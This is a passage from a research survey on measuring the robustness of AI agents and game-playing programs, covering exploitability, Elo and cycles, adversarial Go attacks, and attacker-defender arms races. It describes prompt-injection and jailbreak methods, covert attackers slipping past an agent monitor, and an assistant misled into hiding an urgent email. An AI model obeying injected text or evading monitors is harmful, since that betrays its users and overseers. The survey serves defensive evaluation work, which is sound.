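The bounds also depended on small choices in the attacker's design. A program that always calls loses about 50 big blinds per hand to an ideal opponent. Local best response won nothing from it when limited to folding and calling, 34 big blinds per hand when it could also make two sizes of bet, and 49 when it could bet only in the last two rounds. Against one of the older competitors, restricting bets to the last two rounds raised its winnings from 619 to 5,062 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The restriction helped in both cases because the attacker was greedy and otherwise bet too early.

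Newer programs are too strong for this attacker. In 2026, Kubíček and colleagues trained a program that roughly tied with a newer version of Slumbot over 900,000 hands. Local best response scored −1,623 against it, a result that gives almost no information about how exploitable the program is. Developers also still compare poker programs by their winnings. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) calls its own program the strongest at no-limit hold'em because it beat Slumbot over 150,000 hands.

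Winnings measure a player's average strength against the opponents it faced, most of whom were not searching for one particular program's weaknesses. Exploitability measures the worst case, so a player can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the small poker game, Timbers and colleagues matched a nearly unexploitable player against a very weak one. The first player won only 30% of what a best response would have won, because an equilibrium strategy avoids losses without targeting an opponent's mistakes.

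Defenders face the same tradeoff. D1 is far more exploitable than the equilibrium mixture, but it does better against an attacker who uses A1 80% of the time. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* describes a compromise, the restricted Nash response. The defender assumes the attacker follows a forecast with some probability and otherwise attacks freely. The defender then plays its equilibrium strategy for that modified game. If the forecast is 80% A1, the defender should play the 3/8 mixture when that probability is below 62.5% and D1 alone when it is above.

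Exploitability and results in direct matches often agree in practice. Over 7,000 training runs on their five games, Rudolph and colleagues found that the learning methods with the lowest exploitability also did best in direct matches.

### A search against network defenders

*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) searches for attackers against programs trained to defend simulated computer networks. Researchers usually test these defenders against a fixed script. Trident instead has one language model summarize records of past attacks, a second plan a strategy, and a third turn the plan into a program. Masukawa and colleagues trained only the planner, with a separate one for each defender.

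On the CAGE 4 benchmark, a defender's score falls further below zero as attacks disrupt the network's ordinary users. These are the average scores against four kinds of attacker:

| Defender | Fixed script | Attacker trained by standard reinforcement learning | Untrained planner | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-MARL3 | −133 | −272 | −598 | −850 |
| MARL | −171 | −262 | −436 | −1,717 |
| GNN | −202 | −311 | −499 | −2,084 |
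| H-MARL4 | −941 | −315 | −1,701 | −2,242 |

Losses were an average of 628% higher with Trident than with the fixed script. Anyone who relied on the script would have underestimated GNN's losses by a factor of ten.

The ranking of the defenders did not change, however. H-MARL3 was best against both attackers, followed by MARL, GNN and H-MARL4. The fixed test's estimates of how much each defender would lose were badly wrong, but they were good enough to pick the best defender. The order of the bottom two is uncertain because they are 158 points apart under Trident, with standard deviations of 111 and 195 over three runs.

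The defenders ranked differently against weaker attackers. H-MARL3 fell to third against the untrained planner and, by a narrow margin, to second against the attacker trained by standard reinforcement learning. These changes do not affect the ranking by worst known result, because exploitability depends only on the strongest attack against each defender, and Trident's was the strongest against all four. A stronger attacker could still change that ranking.

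The 628% figure is a poor guide to which defender is most robust. H-MARL4 had the worst score against Trident, yet its losses grew the least, by 138%, only because they were already so high against the script.

Training an attacker on a particular defender does not guarantee a strong attack either. Masukawa and colleagues trained an attacker by standard reinforcement learning, and it did only a third as much damage to H-MARL4 as the fixed script. On another simulator, CyberWheel, the same method did slightly better than Trident, cutting the defender's score from 4,575 to −66, compared with 36 for Trident. Trident's results are also lower bounds, and its planner was trained to reach milestones such as gaining control of a machine, rather than to maximize the defender's losses.

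### Proving an upper bound

Showing that a defender is robust requires proving that no attack can exceed a certain success rate. The proof must cover untried attacks, so it has to rest on assumptions about what they could achieve.

In *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2020) show how to bound exploitability after exploring only part of a game. They set a lower and an upper limit on the payoffs in each unexplored branch, and assume that any player who deviates gets the best result those limits allow. If neither player could gain much even then, the strategies are close to an equilibrium in the full game. This conclusion holds only if the limits are correct. They also prove that in some games the method requires exploring nearly the whole game.

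For an AI agent, the obvious limit on an untested attack's success rate is 100%, which makes the bound useless. A developer needs a reason to set a lower limit. Suppose every attack other than A1 and A2 would have to get past a check in ordinary program code, and the developer can prove that at most 40% of attempts would. The worst case for D2 is then 50%, even if nobody ever finds the other attacks.

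*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a programming language for agents that labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted. A machine-checked theorem establishes limits on what untrusted data can influence, and one version holds even if the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. The theorem does not cover what an attacker could learn from whether a program finishes, and it does not protect against a developer labeling data wrongly.

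Guarantees this strict are awkward for useful agents, because an assistant that reads email, for example, has to let the email affect what it does. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares an agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and safeguards but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if it leaks only what the imaginary one would also leak. This definition bounds the extra harm from prompt injection, but an agent that meets it could still leak a great deal if its plan is badly designed.

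A proof covers only the attacker goals stated in it. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), a proven boundary prevented every adaptive attacker from authorizing an action. A second defense, which had no such proof, stopped 94% of fixed attacks and 87% of adaptive ones.

Bounds can also depend on the attacker's timing. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that schedule machine maintenance and proves a bound on covert attackers who act in a single time window. A covert attacker who planned afresh in every window still got through at a rate of 0.638. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines a similar problem with certificates based on observed failure rates. In its setting, the attacker remembers everything from testing and does its damage after the evaluator issues the certificate.

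Some apparent upper bounds rely on data from known attacks. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) offers a certificate for SmoothLLM, which defends a model by randomly changing characters in the prompt. The certificate assumes that an attack's success rate falls along a particular curve as more characters change. The curve differs between attacks, so the paper fits one for each combination of model and attack. A new attack may not follow any of these curves.

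### Attackers with limited budgets

The usual objection to exploitability is that it assumes an attacker stronger than any the agent is likely to meet. In a chess example from Timbers and colleagues, a strong program that loses to one very clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. The measure has the same problem with AI agents if attackers can keep trying. Small chances of success add up, so with unlimited tries almost every agent would look equally exploitable.

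Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how much training it takes to find an exploit. The more time their Go program had to think, for example, the longer their attacker took to learn to beat it. More generally, a tester can report the worst case as a function of the attack budget, counting only attacks that cost no more than a stated amount. Suppose that developing A1 takes 10 queries and developing A2 takes 100:

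| Attack budget | Worst case for D1 | Worst case for D2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 queries | 10% | 50% |
| 100 queries | 60% | 50% |

D1 is the better choice if attackers will give up after 10 queries, and D2 is better if they won't. A single exploitability figure would not show this difference.

Setting a budget for attackers can also make it easier to see a defender improve. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training attackers against it at several stages. The attackers won about 1 unit per round from an early version and about 0.25 from later ones. This comparison is fair only if similar effort went into training the attackers each time.

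Each point on such a curve is still a lower bound, because a cleverer attacker may achieve more with the same resources, as Yin and colleagues' improved training method did against Meta-SecAlign-8B. A developer who claims that an agent resists attackers with 100 queries has shown only that the attackers in the test needed more.

The objection is weaker when an attacker can succeed with little computing power. Trident's planner was a small open model with 7 billion parameters, and Masukawa and colleagues used three graphics processors, two of them for training. The poker attacker needed no training and looked only one action ahead. Unlike real opponents, however, it could query a program for how it would play every possible hand.

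## Intransitive strategies and the limits of a single rating

Exploitability describes a defender by its worst case, whereas leaderboards usually combine results against many opponents into one rating per player and sort by it. A single rating works well if results are transitive, meaning that whenever A beats B (wins more than half the time) and B beats C, A also beats C. Results are intransitive when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. No ranking of those three players can agree with all their results.

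Many games have both a ranking and some cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) gives the example of the board game Stratego, where most pieces follow a strict order of rank. But a mine destroys the marshal, a miner can clear the mine, and the marshal captures the miner.

### How Elo works

The best-known rating system is Elo, which Arpad Elo designed for chess. Each player *i* has one rating *r_i*, and the predicted result depends only on the difference between two ratings:

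P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r_j* − *r_i*)/400))

Equal ratings give a 50% chance, a lead of 200 points gives about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. After each game, the rating changes:

new *r_i* = old *r_i* + *K* × (*S* − P)

Here *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* is a step size, often 16 or 32. With *K* = 32, a player gains 16 points for beating an equally rated opponent, 29 for beating one rated 400 points higher, and 3 for beating one rated 400 points lower.

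Researchers who already have all the results usually fit every rating at once, so that the order of the games doesn't matter. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that the ratings stop changing when each player's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. If all pairs play equally often, Elo therefore ranks players by their total wins, regardless of which opponents they beat.

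In rock-paper-scissors, each move always beats one of the other two and always loses to the third. Their win totals are equal, so Elo gives them the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning in games whose results are certain. More games would not help, because the totals would stay equal.

Elo can also misrate agents when one is clearly best. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which agent C usually beats both A and B but gets the same rating as A. Adding copies of an agent can change the ratings too, a problem Nash averaging was designed to solve.

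*RoboPhD* (2026), which uses Elo to select agents that write database queries, takes a more favorable view, saying that Elo naturally accommodates rock-paper-scissors dynamics. In its example, A beats B on one sample of questions, B beats C on another, and C beats A on a third. But each agent has a single accuracy score on any one sample, so a cycle can only come from comparing different samples. Elo is a reasonable way to average over differences between samples, but it can't represent a game like rock-paper-scissors itself, in which the same cycle holds every time.

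### Splitting a table into a ranking and a cycle

Balduzzi and colleagues work out how much of a table of win rates one rating per player can explain. They first convert the win rates to log-odds. If *i* beats *j* with probability *p*, the log-odds *L*(*i*, *j*) are the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). An even match has log-odds of zero, and swapping the players reverses the sign.

Elo assumes that the log-odds are simply the difference between two ratings. If A is 2 above B and B is 1 above C, then A must be 3 above C. The differences cancel on a round trip from A to B to C and back to A, so Elo can reproduce a table exactly if and only if every trio satisfies this condition:

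*L*(A, B) + *L*(B, C) + *L*(C, A) = 0

For any other table, the Hodge decomposition separates the log-odds into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Each player's rating is its average log-odds against all players, including itself at zero. The differences between these ratings are the transitive part, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

Suppose A beats B at odds of 4 to 1, B beats C at 8 to 1, and C beats A at 2 to 1. Logarithms to base 2 keep the numbers simple:

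| Pairing | Win rate | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B against C | 89% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C against A | 67% | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The log-odds add up to 6, so no set of Elo ratings fits. A's average is (0 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1/3, B's is (0 − 2 + 3)/3 = 1/3, and C's is (0 + 1 − 3)/3 = −2/3. Using these averages as ratings puts A and B level, although A wins 80% of their games. It also predicts that A beats C two times in three, although C beats A that often. Elo's usual fitting method gives slightly different ratings, but it also makes A the favorite against C, with a 62% chance of winning.

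A nonzero sum does not always mean there is a cycle. If A beat C at 4 to 1 in the same example, A would beat both rivals and B would beat C, yet the sum would be 2 + 3 − 2 = 3. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that Elo can misrank players even when there is no cycle. Suppose player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Across their two pairings, player 1 averages 1.10 wins and player 2 averages 1.40, so Elo ranks player 2 first even though it usually loses to player 1.

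### Multidimensional Elo

Balduzzi and colleagues extend Elo by adding a cyclic term. In the simplest version, each player gets two more numbers, *x* and *y*, and the predicted log-odds become:

*r_i* − *r_j* + (*x_i* *y_j* − *y_i* *x_j*)

The extra numbers are each agent's coordinates on a plane. The three agents above fit when A, B and C are a third of a turn apart on a circle of radius 1.52. The new term adds 2 to each agent's log-odds against the next one around the circle, which is the cyclic part. Tables with more players may need more pairs of coordinates.

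They tested this on results from eight Go programs: seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival called Zen. One AlphaGo version used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another used a policy network, which suggests moves. Those two and Zen formed a cycle:

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
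| Policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings, and multidimensional Elo picked the right one in all three.

A model with more numbers can fit almost any table better, so a fairer test is to predict results left out of the fit. Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the results from a range of games and compared how well several rating methods predicted them. Their own method, which gives each player two numbers, did better on average than either Elo or multidimensional Elo, and it helped most in strongly cyclic games. Extra numbers made the predictions worse on tables of pure noise.

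The cyclic numbers improve predictions but don't rank the agents. A developer choosing between the three agents on the circle would learn which one beats which, but would still need another reason to pick one.

### Ratings for attacks and defenses

An attack table records results between defenses and attacks, never between two defenses. For such tables, Balduzzi and colleagues give each agent a skill and each task a difficulty. One number per defense and one per attack are enough to describe the table if every result is the sum of a defense effect and an attack effect.

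A single rating for each attack and defense predicts poorly in the earlier table of two defenses and two attacks. Attacks succeed 35% of the time on average against both D1 and D2, so ratings based on averages treat the defenses as equal. They predict that A1 succeeds 30% of the time and A2 succeeds 40% of the time, whichever defense they face. The true rates for A1 and A2 are 10% and 60% against D1, and 50% and 20% against D2, so every prediction is off by 20 points. An attacker facing D2 who chose A2 for its higher rating would be choosing the weaker attack.

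The network defenders that Masukawa and colleagues tested are a less extreme case. Their ranking changed with the attacker, so one rating per defender cannot account for the results. Still, Trident was the strongest attacker against every defender, and H-MARL3 was the best defender against Trident, so the two sides would settle on that pair rather than keep cycling through strategies.

However, there may be a cycle that the table doesn't show. Trident's column contains the results of four planners, one for each defender, and a planner trained against one defender might do badly against another. Testing all four planners against all four defenders would show whether there is a cycle.

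### How common cycles are

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that cycles are most common at middling levels of skill. If height represents skill and width the amount of cycling, the game looks like a spinning top. Average players can have many different styles, each good against some opponents and bad against others. The strongest players have fewer good options, so style matters less and the top narrows. The bottom is also narrow, because few strategies lose to everything.

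They also prove that enormous cycles exist. Suppose each player can send *n* bits of information through its moves while either side can still win. Then any pattern of wins and losses among 2^*n* strategies is possible, including one giant cycle. Players use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following, then win or deliberately lose depending on the opponent's strategy. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody trying to win would play these strategies, so the proof is little guide to how often cycles occur among serious players.

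The evidence for the spinning top comes from samples of strategies. For most games, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players by varying how far ahead a search program looked and which random seed it used, and they added players that tried to lose. They then computed a Nash equilibrium, removed the strategies in its support as a group, and repeated this with the remaining strategies. A large group means that many strategies are needed to cover one another's weaknesses. In all nine real games they studied, including tic-tac-toe and StarCraft II, the largest groups were in the middle.

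Uneven sampling of strategies may account for part of this shape, but human games show a similar pattern. *JiangJun* (2023) analyzed more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found the most intransitivity at middle ratings.

Cycles may not be rare among strong defenders of AI agents. Czarnecki and colleagues set out to describe games that people enjoy, and they found exceptions to their pattern among games that theorists invented. One exception is Blotto, in which players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. In Blotto, the groups of strategies that beat one another in cycles keep growing as skill rises. Spreading limited safeguards over many possible points of attack looks more like Blotto than like chess.

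Bertrand and colleagues think many real games are transitive and that Elo's bigger problem is assuming that log-odds are additive. When a game is mainly transitive, their method gives each player a strength *u* and a consistency *v*, and predicts that player *i* beats player *j* with log-odds *v_i* *v_j* (*u_i* − *u_j*). A consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. The researchers applied the method to 4.7 million chess games and 1.7 million StarCraft II games. Among pairs of chess players with more than 80 games against each other, the main pattern was fully transitive. StarCraft II was less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

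Their method extracts only the largest pattern in a table, so it could miss smaller cycles. Lanctot and colleagues cite work by Sanjaya and colleagues that did find intransitivity in human chess.

### Evidence from tournaments of AI agents

In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had eight language models write programs that competed in six games, then fitted Elo ratings to the results of 1,680 tournaments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first overall but fourth at poker. GPT-5 mini ranked second at poker but last at Core War, in which programs try to disable each other. The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of games, much as a ranking of defenses depends on the mix of attacks. It can depend on the mix even if the results within each game are transitive.

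Upsets also occur within one game. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten models played 900,000 hands of two-player poker. GPT-5 mini lost the most chips overall, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash Preview. These upsets alone do not prove a cycle. The other seven models all beat GPT-5 mini, so a cycle would also require one of the Gemini models to beat one of those seven.

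The strongest evidence of intransitivity comes from programs trained specifically for a game. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents to play the card game Exploding Kittens and ran a tournament among 50 of them, with 500 games per pair. In 15% of the trios drawn from the top 20, the first agent beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. The agent with the highest rating ranked eighth by number of opponents beaten, because large wins against weak opponents raised its rating even though it lost to 11 others.

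Many of the cycles behind the 15% figure could be noise. If every result were a coin toss, 25% of trios would form cycles. The agents were also closely matched. In a playoff among 20 of them, the winner lost no matchup but won only 54.5% of its games, and the margin of error for a pair with 500 games is about 4.4 percentage points.

Another of Ananda Kumar's results is harder to explain by chance. In 26 of the 190 pairs among the top 20, the 95% confidence interval for the lower-rated agent's win rate was entirely above 50%. If all the agents were equally good, we would expect fewer than five such pairs. One rating per agent is therefore not enough here, but the win rates might still be transitive without being additive.

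Training also affected which opponents an agent could beat. Agents that kept practicing against fixed outside opponents did best against a random player, a rule-based program and two language models, but ranked near the bottom against the other trained agents. A developer who hardens a defender against one family of attackers could see a similar tradeoff.

### Telling a cycle from noise

Luck can easily make evenly matched players appear to form a cycle. The narrowest winning margin in the Go cycle is Zen's 60% win rate against the value-network version. Between equal players, a given player would win at least 60% of the games about 25% of the time in a 20-game match, but only about 0.3% of the time in a 200-game match.

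A sensible minimum is to check that all three results in a cycle are clearly different from 50%. Close matches need many games, because the margin of error falls to 5 percentage points only after about 400 games and to 2 points after about 2,400.

This check can still produce false alarms when researchers search many trios. Suppose A really beats B, B really beats C, and A and C are equally strong. By chance, C will appear to clearly beat A about 2.5% of the time, which completes a false cycle. Twenty players form 1,140 trios, so a few false cycles would not be surprising. The simplest remedy is to have the suspected trio play new games and see whether the cycle reappears.

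Researchers can also simulate the whole tournament many times. They fit Elo ratings to the real results, use the predicted probabilities to generate the same number of games in each simulation, and count the cycles. If the real tournament has more cycles than nearly all the simulated ones, Elo ratings plus chance explain its cycles poorly.

A stable ranking is not evidence against cycles. Yang and colleagues resampled their data and found that more than 98% of pairs stayed in the same order, which suggests they had enough games to estimate the ratings. But in the three-agent example, more games would only reduce the uncertainty in Elo's prediction that A should beat C.

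A biased test can produce false cycles that more data will not remove. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges of other models' answers. On individual questions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three models formed a cycle 4% to 8% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so 21% to 23% of the time, close to the rate expected from random choices, largely because its choice often depended on which answer it saw first.

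Xu and colleagues then averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders, and found no cycles among 20 models. A few cycles appeared when they used a single comparison in random order. In attack tests, a judge that makes different mistakes on different defenses could create false reversals in the same way.

In an attack table, the evidence is a pair of reversals in which each attack works better against a different defense and each defense works better against a different attack. With rates like those of D1 and D2, 50 attempts per combination would be plenty. Strong agents are much harder to test. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time against one defense and 2% against another, the tester needs about 1,100 attempts on each before the difference exceeds the margin of error, and must then show the opposite difference for a second attack.

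## Telling progress from cycling when both sides learn

Intransitivity is a property of a table of results, and it can exist even if no player ever changes strategy. Cycling happens over time, when players who keep adapting to each other return to strategies they used before. Wang and colleagues found intransitivity without cycling. A human amateur beat their Go attacker, the attacker beat KataGo, and KataGo beats human professionals, let alone amateurs, so the results form a loop.

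The earlier example with two defenses and two attacks does produce cycling if each side keeps switching to its best response to the other's latest strategy:

| Latest change | Defense in use | Attack in use | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker switches to A2 | D1 | A2 | 60% |
| Defender switches to D2 | D2 | A2 | 20% |
| Attacker switches to A1 | D2 | A1 | 50% |
| Defender switches to D1 | D1 | A1 | 10% |

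The attacker then switches back to A2, and the sequence repeats without end.

Every defender update in the table cuts the attack success rate by 40 points, so a developer who measured only the current attack before and after each update would report a large improvement every time. But after two updates the agent is using D1 again, and A2 succeeds against it as often as before.

The progress is false because each update undoes the previous one's gains. Trained models can lose old defenses this way without anyone deciding to drop them, which researchers call forgetting. If the training data contains only the newest attacks, training doesn't reward the model for still resisting the old ones.

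### Averaging over past opponents

In 1951, George Brown proposed a remedy called fictitious play. Each player chooses its best response to the average of the opponent's past moves instead of to the latest one. In the example, the defender picks D1 whenever A1 makes up more than half of past attacks, and the attacker picks A2 whenever D1 makes up more than 3/8 of past defenses.

Suppose the players start with D1 and A1, choose at the same time in each round, and keep their current strategy in a tie. Over the first 1,000 rounds, the defender uses D1 400 times and the attacker uses A1 502 times, compared with equilibrium shares of 37.5% and 50%. A defender who drew at random from its 1,000 past choices would concede at most 36%, one percentage point more than the value of the game.

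The averages settle because each new round changes them less as the history grows. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that they approach an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. Her proof assumes that both players find exact best responses, which attackers and defenders trained by trial and error seldom do.

The players' individual choices don't settle, however. Late in those 1,000 rounds, the defender uses D2 for 134 rounds in a row, but in the last round it uses D1. A developer who shipped only the latest version would ship D1, which A2 beats 60% of the time. The robust defender is the random mixture of all the past versions.

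### An experiment with longer memory

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested how much a memory of past opponents helps. They had a language model write and modify programs for the game Core War. In each round they searched for a program that did well against the champions of earlier rounds, and the best one became the next champion.

In one experiment, training each new program against ten past champions instead of only the latest one reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among trios of champions by 77%.

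They also tested the champions on 317 human-written programs that the search had not seen. On average, later champions beat or tied with more of these programs than earlier ones. This was true for every memory length, including the shortest, which produced the most cycles. A run can therefore contain many cycles and still make progress against programs from outside the search.

Training against a single fixed opponent worked much less well. Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate program to beat each of 294 human-written ones. As a group, the evolved programs beat or tied with 96% of the human ones, but the average evolved program beat or tied with only 28%. A group score like this would overstate an agent's robustness if its developer had a different patch for every known attack but could install only one at a time.

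The champions' behavior also changed less and less from round to round. Kumar and colleagues point out that this slowdown is partly built into the method, because each new opponent makes up a smaller share of the total, so it may only partly reflect progress toward an ideal strategy. The 317 human programs are also a fixed test set. Nobody wrote a new program to beat the final champions, so the experiment measures how general the champions were but not how exploitable they were.

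### The cross-generation table

A developer can check whether training is making progress by saving a copy of the attacker and the defender after every round, then playing every saved defender against every saved attacker. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced a version of this test in 1995 for simulated pursuers and evaders. They played the best player of each generation against the best opponent of every earlier generation.

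For two trips around the loop in the example, the table of attack success rates looks like this:

| | Attacker 1 (A2) | Attacker 2 (A1) | Attacker 3 (A2) | Attacker 4 (A1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 (D1) | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Defender 2 (D2) | 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Defender 3 (D1) | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Defender 4 (D2) | 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% |

The first column shows the forgetting. Attacker 1 succeeds 20% of the time against defender 2 but 60% of the time against defender 3.

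If both sides were making steady progress, new defenders would do well against all the old attackers, and new attackers would do well against all the old defenders. The attackers' success rates would be low in the bottom left of the table and high in the top right. If training had stagnated, the rates would be about the same throughout the table.

A table full of zeros is hard to interpret. The defender may be excellent, or the attacker may have fallen so far behind that it no longer learns, like the first attacker that Yin and colleagues trained against Meta-SecAlign-8B. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call the second case disengagement. The defender then stops improving too, because every version of it wins.

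Cycling can also be hard to recognize. Cliff and Miller expected it to produce regular diagonal bands when they shaded the table by result. Cartlidge and Bullock looked at 22 published plots and found none with regular bands. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten looked like tartan, an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles. Some researchers had taken the tartan pattern as evidence of cycling.

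Cartlidge and Bullock tested this by evolving two populations of 20 players for rock-paper-scissors, a game in which they knew cycling would occur. With a simple encoding of strategies, the populations cycled about once every 40 generations and produced clear bands. But Cartlidge and Bullock found that irregular cycling produces a tartan pattern, and so can random drift, in which strategies change without either side responding to the other.

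They advise looking at what the players do as well as who wins. In rock-paper-scissors, they marked every generation in which one population's best player mostly chose paper or the other's mostly chose rock, and the repeating sequence was obvious. A developer could similarly label each saved attack by its method and check whether old methods keep coming back in the same order.

### The contest over KataGo

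Go has had several rounds of real attack and defense. Wang and colleagues first trained an attacker that won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. They then added a rule to KataGo that blocked this attack and trained a second attacker against the patched program. The second attacker won more than 97% of games against the ordinary KataGo at superhuman strength, and still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

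In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding positions based on this attack to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, report that the resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. Attackers tuned to the new networks did much better. These are their win rates when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a measure of how much it searches before each move:

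| KataGo network | Training on the attack | Win rate of an attacker tuned to it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% |

Training each attacker took between 9% and 13% of the computation used to train the network it attacked. The rising numbers after May 2023 show that more than a year of training on one family of attacks had not stopped that family from working. They don't prove that KataGo became weaker, because each number comes from a different attacker.

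Tseng and colleagues then ran their own arms race, starting from the June 2022 network and the attacker that had beaten it. In each of nine rounds, the defender trained first, playing 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped improving. The attacker then trained against the frozen defender until it won most of its games or used up its training budget.

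The cross-generation table showed steady progress on both sides. Defenders with at least 16 visits usually beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, and attackers usually beat the earlier defenders. Forgetting was not a problem for the defenders, probably because their training data still included games from every previous round.

The table also showed that some defenders were less robust than they had looked. The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the defenders they had trained on, but the ninth attacker beat all three of those defenders. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

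The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the ninth attacker, which trained directly against it, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training all the attackers took 26% as much computation as training the defender.

The researchers also trained a new attacker outside the arms race, starting from an early version of the 2022 attacker and without access to the defenders from the intermediate rounds. Its training took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, and it won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits. Another new attacker, which started from the finished 2022 version, won 91% at the same setting.

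The defender's success against past attackers therefore did not predict its results against new ones. All the attackers in the arms race descended from a single ancestor and used variations of its strategy. People find these variations easy to defend against once they understand the underlying strategy, but the defender seems to have learned each one separately. A cross-generation table can't reveal this weakness, because it includes only the opponents that one run produced.

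The training gave the defender some protection. Against the final defender at 4,096 visits, the attacker that had won 81% of games won only 4%, while the 2022 attacker had beaten the original network 97% of the time at that setting. The most dangerous attacker at high search was the ninth one trained in the arms race, so a tester who used only outside attackers would have missed it.

In exchange, the defender became weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games to the network it had started from when both used 4,096 visits. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for attack methods that need less computation, so that a defender can train against a much wider variety of attacks.

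They also tested a Go program with a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness. An attacker tuned to that program won 78% of games, even when the program used 65,536 visits. They now suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays opponents like itself may never have to correct a mistake they share.

### Three definitions of robustness

Winning and losing percentages leave open what would count as a robust Go program, so Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions:

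- *Human robustness* means that a person of ordinary skill could not take over some of the program's decisions and consistently get a much better result. An observer who knows everything picks the moments when the person steps in, but the person gets no benefit of hindsight.
- *Training-compute robustness* is the least computation anyone needs to train an attacker that wins a stated share of games, using no more computation per move than the defender.
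- *Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly the defender's win rate rises as it spends more computation on each move.

The final defender in the arms race fails the first test, because amateurs can defend against attacks that almost always beat it. On the second measure, an attacker using less than 5% of the defender's training computation beat it most of the time at 512 visits. This is only an upper limit on the computation needed, since another attack might need less.

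The third measure depends on the attacker. When the defender's search increased eightfold, from 512 visits to 4,096, the outside attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4%. When it increased sixteenfold, from 4,096 visits to 65,536, the ninth attacker's win rate fell only from 59% to 42%. Tseng and colleagues therefore judge a defender by the attacker against which extra search helps least.

They think the definitions also apply to more general AI agents. The assistant that hid an urgent email because a marketing message told it to would fail the human robustness test, since any competent human assistant would have mentioned the email. Training-compute robustness is a kind of attack budget, with the advantage that a tester can express it as a fraction of the compute used to train the defender.

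### Language models trained against each other

Two recent projects have trained language models to attack and defend at the same time. Both deal with jailbreaks in conversation, not with agents that use tools.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers the rewritten version without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A second model judges the answer. The defender gains points for safe answers and loses points for refusing harmless requests. The attacker's score is the reverse, apart from small bonuses for following the rules.

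Wen, He and colleagues (2026) use separate models for the attacker and defender in *MAGIC* because they believe opposite goals interfere with each other inside one model. The attacker first trains on examples of 20 rewriting strategies. The two models then take turns, each training while the other is frozen.

Wen and colleagues compared both methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The first two rows below are fixed sets of adversarial prompts. The others are published attack methods that neither project used in training and that search for a prompt or conversation that works:

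| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest (fixed) | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| WildJailbreak (fixed) | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |
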